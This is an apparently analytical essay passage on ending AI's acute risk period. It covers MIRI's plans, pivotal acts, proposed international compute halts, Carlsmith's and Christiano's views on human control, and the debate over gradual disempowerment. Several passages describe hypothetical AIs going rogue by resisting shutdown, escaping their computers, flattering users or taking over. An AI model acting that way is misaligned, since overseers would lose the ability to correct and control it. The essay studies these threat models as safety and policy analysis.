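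It's less clear that the reflection would produce an answer. Philosophers have argued about the good life for over two thousand years without agreeing, and more time may not help. Ideas can also spread because they are catchy or useful to someone powerful. Ord suggests that a culture of rigorous debate would give truth more influence over which ideas succeed, though that is far from a guarantee. He asks only that people be confident enough about the broad direction before each irreversible step, which doesn't require complete agreement.

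An aligned superintelligence might do centuries of moral philosophy in a few days, so the reflection might not need to be long. But people would then have to decide whether to accept conclusions they hadn't reached themselves. And if the AI's builders had to give it a full set of values at the start, much of the reflection would have to happen before existential security was achieved, when there is least time for it.

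Someone would also have to enforce the wait. Even if nearly everyone agreed not to settle other star systems until humanity had decided how to do it, a group that left early could claim the best resources and spread its own values, which would give every other group a reason to leave first. To prevent this, an authority would need to detect and stop launches anywhere. It would probably also have to decide which actions counted as irreversible and when the reflection was over. Bostrom's warning about repression by a world authority would apply to it. Ord's risk budget is also hard to enforce over time, since a careful generation can't stop its descendants from being reckless. For this reason, Thorstad describes existential risk as a coordination problem between generations.

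The long reflection is supposed to end, so it isn't meant to be a form of lock-in. But it could become one if the people in charge kept extending it, and the result would be permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense. A fixed end date would prevent this but might force a choice before people were ready. The wait isn't neutral either. If the authority banned radical changes to human biology, people who wanted them would live and die without them.

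A narrower version looks easier to defend. People could restrict a short list of irreversible actions, leave everything else open, and agree on a procedure for changing the list. This would still need an enforcer, but a less powerful one. Some permanence is unavoidable, because safeguards that a later generation could easily abolish wouldn't keep existential risk low.

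## Ending the acute risk period as the exit condition

Existential security requires every existential risk to be low and stay low, which is more than AI researchers could deliver by themselves. Some of them have a narrower target. On their view, AI safety work has done its job once nobody can any longer cause an existential catastrophe by building AI. Until then the world is in the acute risk period, when somebody may build such an AI and nothing reliable prevents it. Ending this period would leave nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political oppression for other people to deal with. (Human extinction would end it too, since nobody would be left to build anything, so the condition has to include getting there without a catastrophe.)

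An early statement of this view is the "strategic background" that MIRI (2017) published with its yearly appeal for donations.

### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI started from the outcome it wanted and worked backwards to the present, asking at each step what would most likely have to happen just before. This produced a chain of eight links.

In the final stage, humanity works out the best possible future for all sentient beings and brings it about. MIRI said it could describe very little of that future with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to carry out their own idea of it would probably get the idea wrong and execute it badly. People therefore need a stable period first, much like Ord's long reflection, to improve their judgement and learn to align fully autonomous AI.

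The stable period can't begin while somebody might destroy the world next year, so the acute risk period has to end first. MIRI favors this order because it expects irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically badly if people make them under strong time pressure. For example, a team might be able to give a superintelligence permanent instructions for the whole galaxy, but know that a careless rival will launch its own system on Saturday. The team would have to write down everything worth having by Friday, with no chance to correct it later. It would do better to use its AI only to remove the immediate danger and leave decisions about the galaxy for another century.

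MIRI expected that someone would need a powerful new technology to remove the danger. It thought several technologies might be enough, but that AGI would arrive before any of them. It therefore thought the most likely route was to have early AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of specific scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to produce such a technology. This required what MIRI called "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed for those tasks.

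A project that built such a system would need a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, along with tight security and sound leadership. Its developers would also have to understand the system well enough to account for what all its advanced computation was doing, much as the engineers of a secure program can explain why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. MIRI doubted that anyone could align most kinds of AGI after the fact without years of delay. It therefore wanted researchers to start steering towards kinds that are comparatively easy to understand and align, and it directed its own research to that end. In 2017, it believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

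Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to correct two misunderstandings of the chain in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. Some readers took it for MIRI's own plan, when it described what would least surprise MIRI if everything went well. It also didn't predict that everything would go well, so someone can accept every link and still expect disaster. Similarly, if a long shot wins a horse race, the most likely explanation may be that the favourites fell, but that doesn't make the favourites likely to fall.

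Others misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as they could get away with. "Minimal" refers to capabilities. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer their system for safety and leave out every capability they could do without, because each one adds difficulty and another way to fail. Similarly, someone who needs to get one ambulance across a river might build a single-lane bridge strong enough for a tank. One reader asked about running a system with a known flaw while keeping it too weak for the flaw to show. The reply was that a project relying much on this would probably already be in a really bad position, since a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out far smarter than intended.

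MIRI couldn't postpone every question about values, because a project able to stop everybody else from building AGI would be enormously powerful from the first day of the stable period. MIRI's conditions for such a project therefore include "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". According to a later comment on Bensinger's post, these mean that non-technical leaders must not be able to interfere if the technical leaders need to abandon the project, and that the project must care about people alive today as well as the far future, without rushing to carry out every idea that sounds good. People would have to judge the character of those involved before the acute risk period ended, when they have the least time to do it.

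### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Writers around MIRI use "pivotal act" for a step decisive enough to change the whole future. Yudkowsky's 2015 definition, quoted in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". One example, from *AGI Ruin*, is stopping every other dangerous AGI.

Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. When a favourite project turns out to matter less than they hoped, people will be tempted to argue that it still contributes to something important. An AI that could tell which mathematical statements are provable would help mathematicians, and mathematics may help with alignment, but the AI would be only one of many contributions. An AI that made working digital copies of human researchers might qualify, provided there was no other way to make them.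 The copies could do centuries of alignment research that would otherwise be rushed.

On this definition, delaying AGI by ten years is not a pivotal act, since a billion years later the delay may have made no difference. One comment on the post sensibly adds that securing six years is enough if somebody has a second plan that will work as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Similarly, a slowdown doesn't end the acute risk period, but it helps anyone who has a way of ending it and needs more time. This is a reply to Miotti's claim, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), that simply slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

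Yudkowsky holds that no action weak enough to be safe could stop every other developer. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees, and concludes that no single organisation should try to stop the others. A laboratory that meant to force its rivals to stop would frighten them, and they would hurry to act first. It would also have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and ignore national borders, and its chief executive might well wonder when those people would turn against the company. Critch thinks these side effects could prevent the act or outweigh its benefit.

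Critch would rather reach the same result through a pivotal process, in which many companies and states each do part of the work. His example is a worldwide defence network that detects rogue AI and shuts down the machines running it. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed the network on everybody. If several states and companies designed the network and installed it in their own jurisdictions, the change could come gradually and would cause less alarm. Critch grants that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

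In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with the countries that refused. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for those countries, and whether the world dictatorship running the network would stay friendly to its citizens.

Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force, but it does affect who authorises the force and who can object. Citizens can at least contest a rule their own government has adopted, whereas a laboratory acting for everyone answers to nobody outside it, however good its intentions. A country that never agreed to the rule is coerced in both cases.

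Another commenter, writing about Yudkowsky's definition, objected to looking for decisive acts at all, arguing that a nuclear power station's safety comes from many overlapping protections and very little of it from heroic firefighters. A defender of the concept replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate action. A third participant, who was unsure about pivotal acts, said that many proposals sound helpful, but some may not get the world out of the acute risk period even when combined.

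### From a technology to an agreement

In 2023 MIRI changed its plan for ending the acute risk period. It had lost much of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. Its new priority was to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Under the new plan, the acute risk period still had to end before people settled long-run questions, but ending it would now depend on an agreement between governments rather than on a new technology and a well-run AGI project.

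MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. As a first step it recommends an "off switch", meaning the systems and chain of command governments would need to shut down the most advanced AI projects. They would have to identify the developers, track the hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. A company that pauses by itself doesn't stop its less cautious rivals. MIRI wants the halt to last until people can build a superintelligence that can be aligned, which could easily take several generations of researchers.

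In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at a 2026 conference. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The agreement would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site.

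The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea but necessary here. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the authorities. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' worth of such progress.

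The agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would let members respond to a project to build superintelligence with sanctions and, if everything else failed, with narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the site. It is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, and it specifies the coercion that Yudkowsky said Critch had left vague. MIRI expects governments to approach the agreement in stages, beginning with shared commitments and secure lines of communication. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist yet.

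### What would show that the period is over

A reliable worldwide halt could meet the exit condition on the day it took effect, because nobody could then build a catastrophic AI. But people would still know a good deal about how to build one, so the danger would return if the halt failed. Lifting the halt safely would require much more, because developers would then be free to build superintelligence and the world would have to survive it.

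Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest what governments might look for before lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would have a record of solving problems over many years, and would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. There would also be strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

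*The Problem* argues that an AI with no real chance of taking over may behave quite differently from one that has such a chance, so people can test a theory of alignment only once under the conditions that matter. If MIRI is right, many years of success with weaker systems would not settle whether alignment would hold in an AI that could take over, and any consensus would have to rest largely on theory.

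Even an apparently clear test can mislead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded, but no tester did so on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

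Finke also looks for simpler conditions under which governments might relax limits on AI. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that the danger has passed, and developers could use the waiting time to prepare for a race. Governments could instead wait for several years without serious AI incidents. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident, and a good record under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. A council of experts could probably judge the danger more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently and would be reluctant to give up the decision.

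Existing treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Under MIRI's draft, ending the halt requires the unanimous consent of an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Either government could keep the halt in place indefinitely, and countries outside the council would have no vote even though they share the risk. Either government could also withdraw on 12 months' notice. The full 2025 text requires a departing country to help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, and leaves the country open to sanctions or attack if it tries to build it. It's hard to see who would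 enforce these terms against a nuclear superpower.

Finke prefers a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the member states couldn't agree on these conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member could leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, for example if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

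An advantage of this plan is that nobody needs to specify today what safe superintelligence would require. Its weakness is that a government eager to resume building could reject every condition and extension until the limits lapse. MIRI's limits would not expire, so a government that liked the status quo could block progress long after the danger had passed. If resuming too early could kill everyone, while resuming too late would lose some decades of progress, the limits should stay in force until members agree to lift them. That argument weakens as the delay grows, because a permanent halt could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

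### How long the exit must hold

A halt with a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year has about even odds of lasting 34 years. The table lists the odds for other rates.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

Thirty-four years might cover a few decades of alignment research but probably not the several generations that MIRI considers possible. For a halt to have a 90 percent chance of lasting through three centuries of reflection, its yearly chance of breaking down would have to be below about 0.035 percent.

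Nobody knows the real rate, and the history that Finke collects is mixed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that it had been violated. A halt on superintelligence could likewise stay formally in force after somebody had secretly broken it, and one successful secret project might be enough for a catastrophe. The rate would probably also change over time. It would rise if algorithms kept improving and fall if inspectors became better at finding hidden chips.

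A breakdown matters less if researchers have already succeeded. Let s be the yearly chance that they find a reliable way to build superintelligence safely, and b the yearly chance that the halt breaks down. If both stay constant, the chance that the researchers finish first is roughly

s / (s + b)

With s at 4 percent and b at 2 percent, this is about two-thirds.

The formula helps with a dispute about how strict a halt should be. Some people would keep developing AI until it could automate alignment research, and pause only briefly. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI systems may be unable to solve the hard problems quickly, and that people may be unable to align or control those systems. But strict limits could also slow alignment research, because researchers would have less capable systems to study and work with. Stricter limits improve the odds of researchers finishing first only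 if they reduce the chance of a breakdown (b) by a larger proportion than the chance of success (s). If they halved both, the odds would stay the same.

A breakdown would not itself be a catastrophe. People would keep what they had learned during the halt, and governments might negotiate another. If one breakdown in ten led to extinction and governments restored the halt after the rest, a 2 percent annual chance of breakdown would mean an extinction risk of about 0.2 percent a year. Over a century, that adds up to about 18 percent, slightly more than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks together, so the acute risk period would arguably not have ended.

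## Keeping humans in charge

The world could come out of the acute risk period protected by an AI that nobody can overrule. Many people who write about AI think surviving this way is not enough, and that humans must also stay in control, as the third bar requires. They disagree about how much control humans need, and about whether anyone should build AI that might take it away.

### Solving alignment without settling politics

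In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, and "Benefits" means having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. He considers the alignment problem solved if people achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents (systems that make and carry out plans), and can safely get those agents to do most of the useful things they are capable of.

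An AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it runs on. Humans have lost control when rogue AIs are the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. The AIs don't have to work together for this to happen. Carlsmith points out that humans came to dominate the Earth without any one group coordinating it.

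The definition leaves open what people do with the AI. Benefits requires only that some humans could put superintelligence to good use, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a totalitarian regime might have this access and use it mainly for bad ends. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue, but it would go rogue if it refused to hand back the army when the dictator asked.

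People may also give AIs power voluntarily. Carlsmith doesn't count this as a loss of control, provided that nobody manipulated or coerced them into it. By his definition, AIs could end up running companies, courts and armies without humans losing control. He says this might still be bad, but it's a different problem from AIs seeking power that nobody meant them to have.

Under Carlsmith's definition, a solution also does not have to last. A laboratory could solve the problem while somebody else's rogue AI was already loose and about to win. Ord's existential security would rule this out, but Carlsmith thinks that demanding permanent safety means trying to control the future too much. He regards his definition as an intermediate goal that is very far from enough on its own. He most wants superintelligence to help with the transition itself, such as making the next AI systems safe and deciding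 wisely what to do next. He imagines people still trying to understand and shape their situation, with AIs as honest assistants, and leaves open whether people should eventually hand over more to AIs.

### Help that leaves people in control

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants an AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about how the AI behaves, and acquire resources while remaining in effective control of them. It would also help him make sure that his AI systems kept doing all this. Effective control requires more than legal ownership, because someone can own a company without knowing what it does or how to stop it. An AI that never went rogue could still leave its owner in that position, so Christiano is asking for more than Carlsmith's Safety.

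Christiano thinks AI has to compete on its users' behalf and then give them what it wins, rather than simply shelter them while they grow wiser. When humanity was compared to a child in a sandpit with a parent watching over it, he pointed out that other people would meanwhile be building armies and grabbing resources in space. The child would inherit nothing unless the parent fought on its behalf. He thinks the problem would change profoundly if people could coordinate well enough to make this competition unnecessary.

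### Not building what humans can't control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opposes building AI that humans can't control. *Keep The Future Human*'s chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025) explains why he expects full AGI to be uncontrollable. He argues that a superhuman AI will either obey some human chain of command completely or sometimes act against explicit orders, perhaps to try to help people. He already sees a harmless form of this disobedience in ChatGPT, which refuses to help somebody mix a poison even if that person works for OpenAI.

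Aguirre's example of an OpenAI model refusing a request is weak evidence that people are losing control, because OpenAI wants the model to refuse, as Aguirre acknowledges, and can train the next one differently. A speed limiter also overrides a car's driver. People lose control only when nobody can change the system any more. Aguirre's stronger point is that developers can train an AI to act as if it cares about people, but have no method for making it care deeply and reliably.

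Even a perfectly obedient superhuman AI wouldn't satisfy Aguirre, because a government that saw a rival about to gain one would have a strong motive to attack first. *Keep The Future Human* lists four ways the race to superintelligence could end: somebody stops it by agreement or force, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. In the last case, Aguirre expects the racers to have moved too fast to keep control of what they built.

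He allows that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be a good one for humans, but adds that "it wouldn't be our world". So he seems to regard losing control as a loss in itself, even if people end up safe and comfortable.

### What control adds to survival

The most practical reason for people to keep control is that it lets them correct mistakes. The designers of Tegmark's pleasant enclosure could not fix their instructions once the AI was superintelligent. Control is also easier to give up than to recover, so Carlsmith wants people to be as wise and well informed as possible before they hand over more of it, if they ever do. An off switch isn't enough to correct mistakes, because somebody has to notice a mistake before using the switch. Carlsmith thinks people may quite soon find it hard to understand the choices AI systems make for them.

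Humans make many mistakes, and they would have to design and choose any AI that replaced them. The harder those decisions are to get right, the more humans need a way to reverse them.

Control also lets people defend their own interests. An AI that treats people well today may change as it improves itself, or lose out to another AI that doesn't care about them. People with no power of their own could then only appeal to the AI to treat them well.

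A third reason is that nobody has consented to a handover. In *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the introduction to his series, Carlsmith fears that humans might lose control "permanently, involuntarily, maybe violently". But consent is hard to apply to a whole civilisation. A company that puts an AI in charge of its factories consents only for itself, but thousands of such decisions could affect everyone. And if a chief executive defers to AI because her competitors do, she has agreed under pressure. *Keep The Future Human* predicts that her role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

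These reasons rule out different things. If everyone alive voted for an irrevocable handover, the objection about consent would largely disappear, though people not yet born would not have agreed to it. The worries about mistakes and goodwill would remain.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a seizure of power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need protects people even from rulers who don't care about them. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, the protection weakens.

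A firm might replace its staff with AI because its rivals have done so, and then let AI choose its suppliers and investments too. People lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that gets its revenue from data centres and its security from machines also has less reason to educate its citizens or give way to a strike. It could become an efficient bureaucracy in which people no longer have a meaningful part.

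The argument also applies to culture. Until now, a set of ideas could last only if the people who held it stayed alive and productive. A movement that persuaded its members to stop working and having children would soon shrink. If AI did the work and produced the sermons, songs and films, ideas that harmed people could go on spreading.

Each of these changes can speed up the others. Companies that depend on AI can pay for campaigns in its favour, people who have come to like AI companions may vote to give them rights, and new laws can then let AI systems take over more of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could eventually lose its influence irreversibly, which they count as an existential catastrophe. This could happen even if every step were legal and voluntary and no AI went rogue. The result could pass Carlsmith's test for Safety and still fail the third bar.

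### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that the convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power. Even without wages, people who own capital would earn income from it, and AI could invest it for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition between cheaply made copies would push their wages down towards the cost of running them. The AIs could then save little, and governments could tax what they earned.

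Kulveit answered in the comments that property and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than ever. Another commenter explained that losing wages makes this dangerous, because someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. A third doubted that competition would keep AIs poor, since corporations face competition too, and some still earn more than they spend and use the surplus to grow.

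Small differences in growth could matter a great deal here. Suppose people direct 99 percent of the world's wealth and AI systems direct 1 percent for purposes of their own, and that the ratio of AI-directed to human-directed wealth grows by a fraction g each year. The two shares become equal after

ln 99 / ln(1 + g)

years. This is about 94 years if g is 5 percent and 25 years if g is 20 percent. Davidson is right that people keep their share if AI invests for them as well as it would for itself. They lose it if their AI serves them even slightly worse every year and nobody corrects this.

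He also expects people with money to keep control of culture, because they decide what to buy. He thinks people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats preferences as fixed when culture largely creates them. He points to anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence American politics and some of the richest people in the world. Davidson replies that humans would own the AIs that produce culture. But ownership protects people only if the owners care about more than profit, and a company could make a lot of money from addictive content.

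Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power against their will. If alignment worked, truthful AI assistants would warn them, and a group that small could probably coordinate. Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions even now. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI loyal to the institution might leave its nominal head just as powerless.

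Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, rebels overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to others. The British crown shows that a title can outlast its power, but it's poor evidence that rulers lose power without resisting.

Leaders might also choose to give up power. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a ruler who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over his domain. If enough rulers took such deals, the rest might have to follow to keep up. Cooperation could also fail because no way of dividing the gains is obviously correct.

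Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, complete human disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, likewise lists gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority and the other two dangers among its core problems. But it may make little difference to someone outside the ruling group whether power has gone to AI or to a few dozen people. Whether humanity would still be in control if those few dozen people ruled depends on whose control counts.

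A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* tries to find the root of the disagreement by asking whether people would be safe if everybody had an AI that represented their interests, accepted correction and looked after their assets, much as Christiano hopes. The commenter thinks they would, but suspects that Kulveit and colleagues think people would still lose power. There is some reason to side with the paper, since leaders already ignore good advice, and an honest assistant can't make rival countries trust each other. But people with such help would be far better at noticing that they were losing power and organising against it.

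### Whether people would respond in time

A slow danger gives people time to react. Davidson argues that it makes sense to leave much of the work until the problem is easier to understand and AI can help solve it. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs could research alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. One of the paper's authors replied that companies might not use a solution if it made their systems perform worse than their competitors'.

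Davidson then tried to write the most persuasive version of the story he could. In it, about twenty companies and several groups of countries compete with AIs that don't seek power but pursue their own preferences when they can get away with it. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and prefer AIs that flatter them. Eventually the AIs use more than 99 percent of what they produce for ends that humans don't value. The two sides can't make a deal because each would need to inspect how the other trained its AI, and neither will allow that. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely.

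Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. People interpret what is happening to them and organise, sometimes before what they fear has happened. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a similar break in society, caused by the expectation that AI is about to surpass humans.

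Opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep control, and the customers in his example cause the failure they feared. Much also depends on when people resist. A strike works because somebody needs the strikers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only while armies still use soldiers. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, people might understand the danger better every year while becoming less able to do anything about it. That is a reason to do some of the work early, even if the early signs are easy to see.

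In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he knows of no good solution. Davidson sketches a partial one, in which the state would tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and by law let them spend only the returns. Nobody's income would then depend on a new decision each year to redistribute. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could still repeal the law or seize the money, so citizens would also need some lasting way to stop it.

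## A standard that people with different values can share

People want humans to stay alive and in charge for different reasons. A bishop may believe that God made human beings in his image, a libertarian may object to being anyone's subject, and a father may want his daughter to grow up. The three would struggle to agree on a utopia, but they could easily agree to oppose an AI project that would probably kill them or leave a machine ruling over them. The political case for the minimal success standard is that it requires only this agreement, so governments could act on it without first settling what people should live for.

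Much of the agreement doesn't need a moral theory. American regulators value a safety measure at roughly $10 million for each death they expect it to prevent. About 340 million people live in the United States, so at that rate, removing a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all die would be worth about $3.4 trillion. The exact figure isn't reliable, because regulators chose the $10 million value for things like road safety, where the risks are small and scattered. Still, people who care only about themselves and their compatriots have a strong reason to prevent extinction, while few people have any selfish stake in how well a distant galaxy is used a million years from now.

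### Two kinds of agreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could stay stable when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens endorse the same principles of political justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on those terms, since both believed a ruler should uphold the true religion. In an overlapping consensus, a group that became dominant would still follow the shared principles because it believes in them.

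The difference matters for AI because the lead changes hands so often. Suppose a company that is behind its rivals supports a ban on superintelligence that nobody can control. If it would stop supporting the ban once it took the lead, it has only agreed to a truce. If its directors support the ban because they think nobody should gamble with other people's lives, they will still support it when the company is ahead.

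Rawls offers only limited support for a *minimal* standard, because the principles he had in mind include basic liberties such as freedom of speech and conscience. Citizens who shared those principles would agree on the importance of survival, but they would also insist on these liberties and so would reject a dictatorship even if it kept everybody alive.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a looser kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), in which people agree on a particular decision, as they often do, without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, worry about the ecosystem, or hope that a rare plant will yield a medicine. People can likewise agree to protect the human species for different reasons, since the minimal standard only requires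 them to judge a few outcomes the same way.

An agreement like this is easy to reach, but it can fail in a new case where people's reasons for it lead to different conclusions. Someone who protected the plant for its medicine may lose interest once chemists can make the drug without it. Likewise, someone who wants humanity to survive because only humans can do science and write music may care less about human survival once machines do both.

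### What people have signed

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. According to MIRI, the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. MIRI, which wants governments to stop those companies, quotes the statement in support of its case. They could all accept the statement because it only sets a priority. Someone who wants to forbid building superintelligence can sign it, and so can someone who thinks the safest course is to build it before a careless rival does. The statement doesn't mention humans losing control, so it covers only the first half of the minimal standard.

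In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control to national security and extinction. People could therefore sign for different reasons, and more than 100,000 did. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the three companies and had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

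Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Its central request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), is for the American government to back international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees don't ask anybody to slow down yet. The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. A few days later Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed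 the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

People who disagree about when to slow or stop AI development can still want the ability to do so, which probably explains much of the support for it. Someone who thinks the danger is remote and someone who thinks it is two years away can both want that ability, then disagree for those two years about whether to use it. Agreeing on who would make that decision is harder.

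The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is far more concrete. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

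None of the four commitments mentions extinction or human control. They could make extinction and loss of control less likely, because an AI that broke out of its test environment might be an early sign of one that could take over. But a company could keep all four promises while building a superintelligence it didn't know how to control. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what the auditors must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* offers a more hopeful view of enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD came to the meeting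 but did not sign.

The accord covers AI in general, though its title misleads readers used to the technical meaning of "super intelligence." Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told government agencies to use "super intelligence" instead.

The same substitution appears in the agreement that the United States and China had announced a few days earlier. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions. The American version includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting SI incidents. The Chinese version has the same two items but says "AI" throughout. The two governments didn't need to share a vocabulary, let alone a philosophy, to agree that each should be able to warn the other when something goes wrong.

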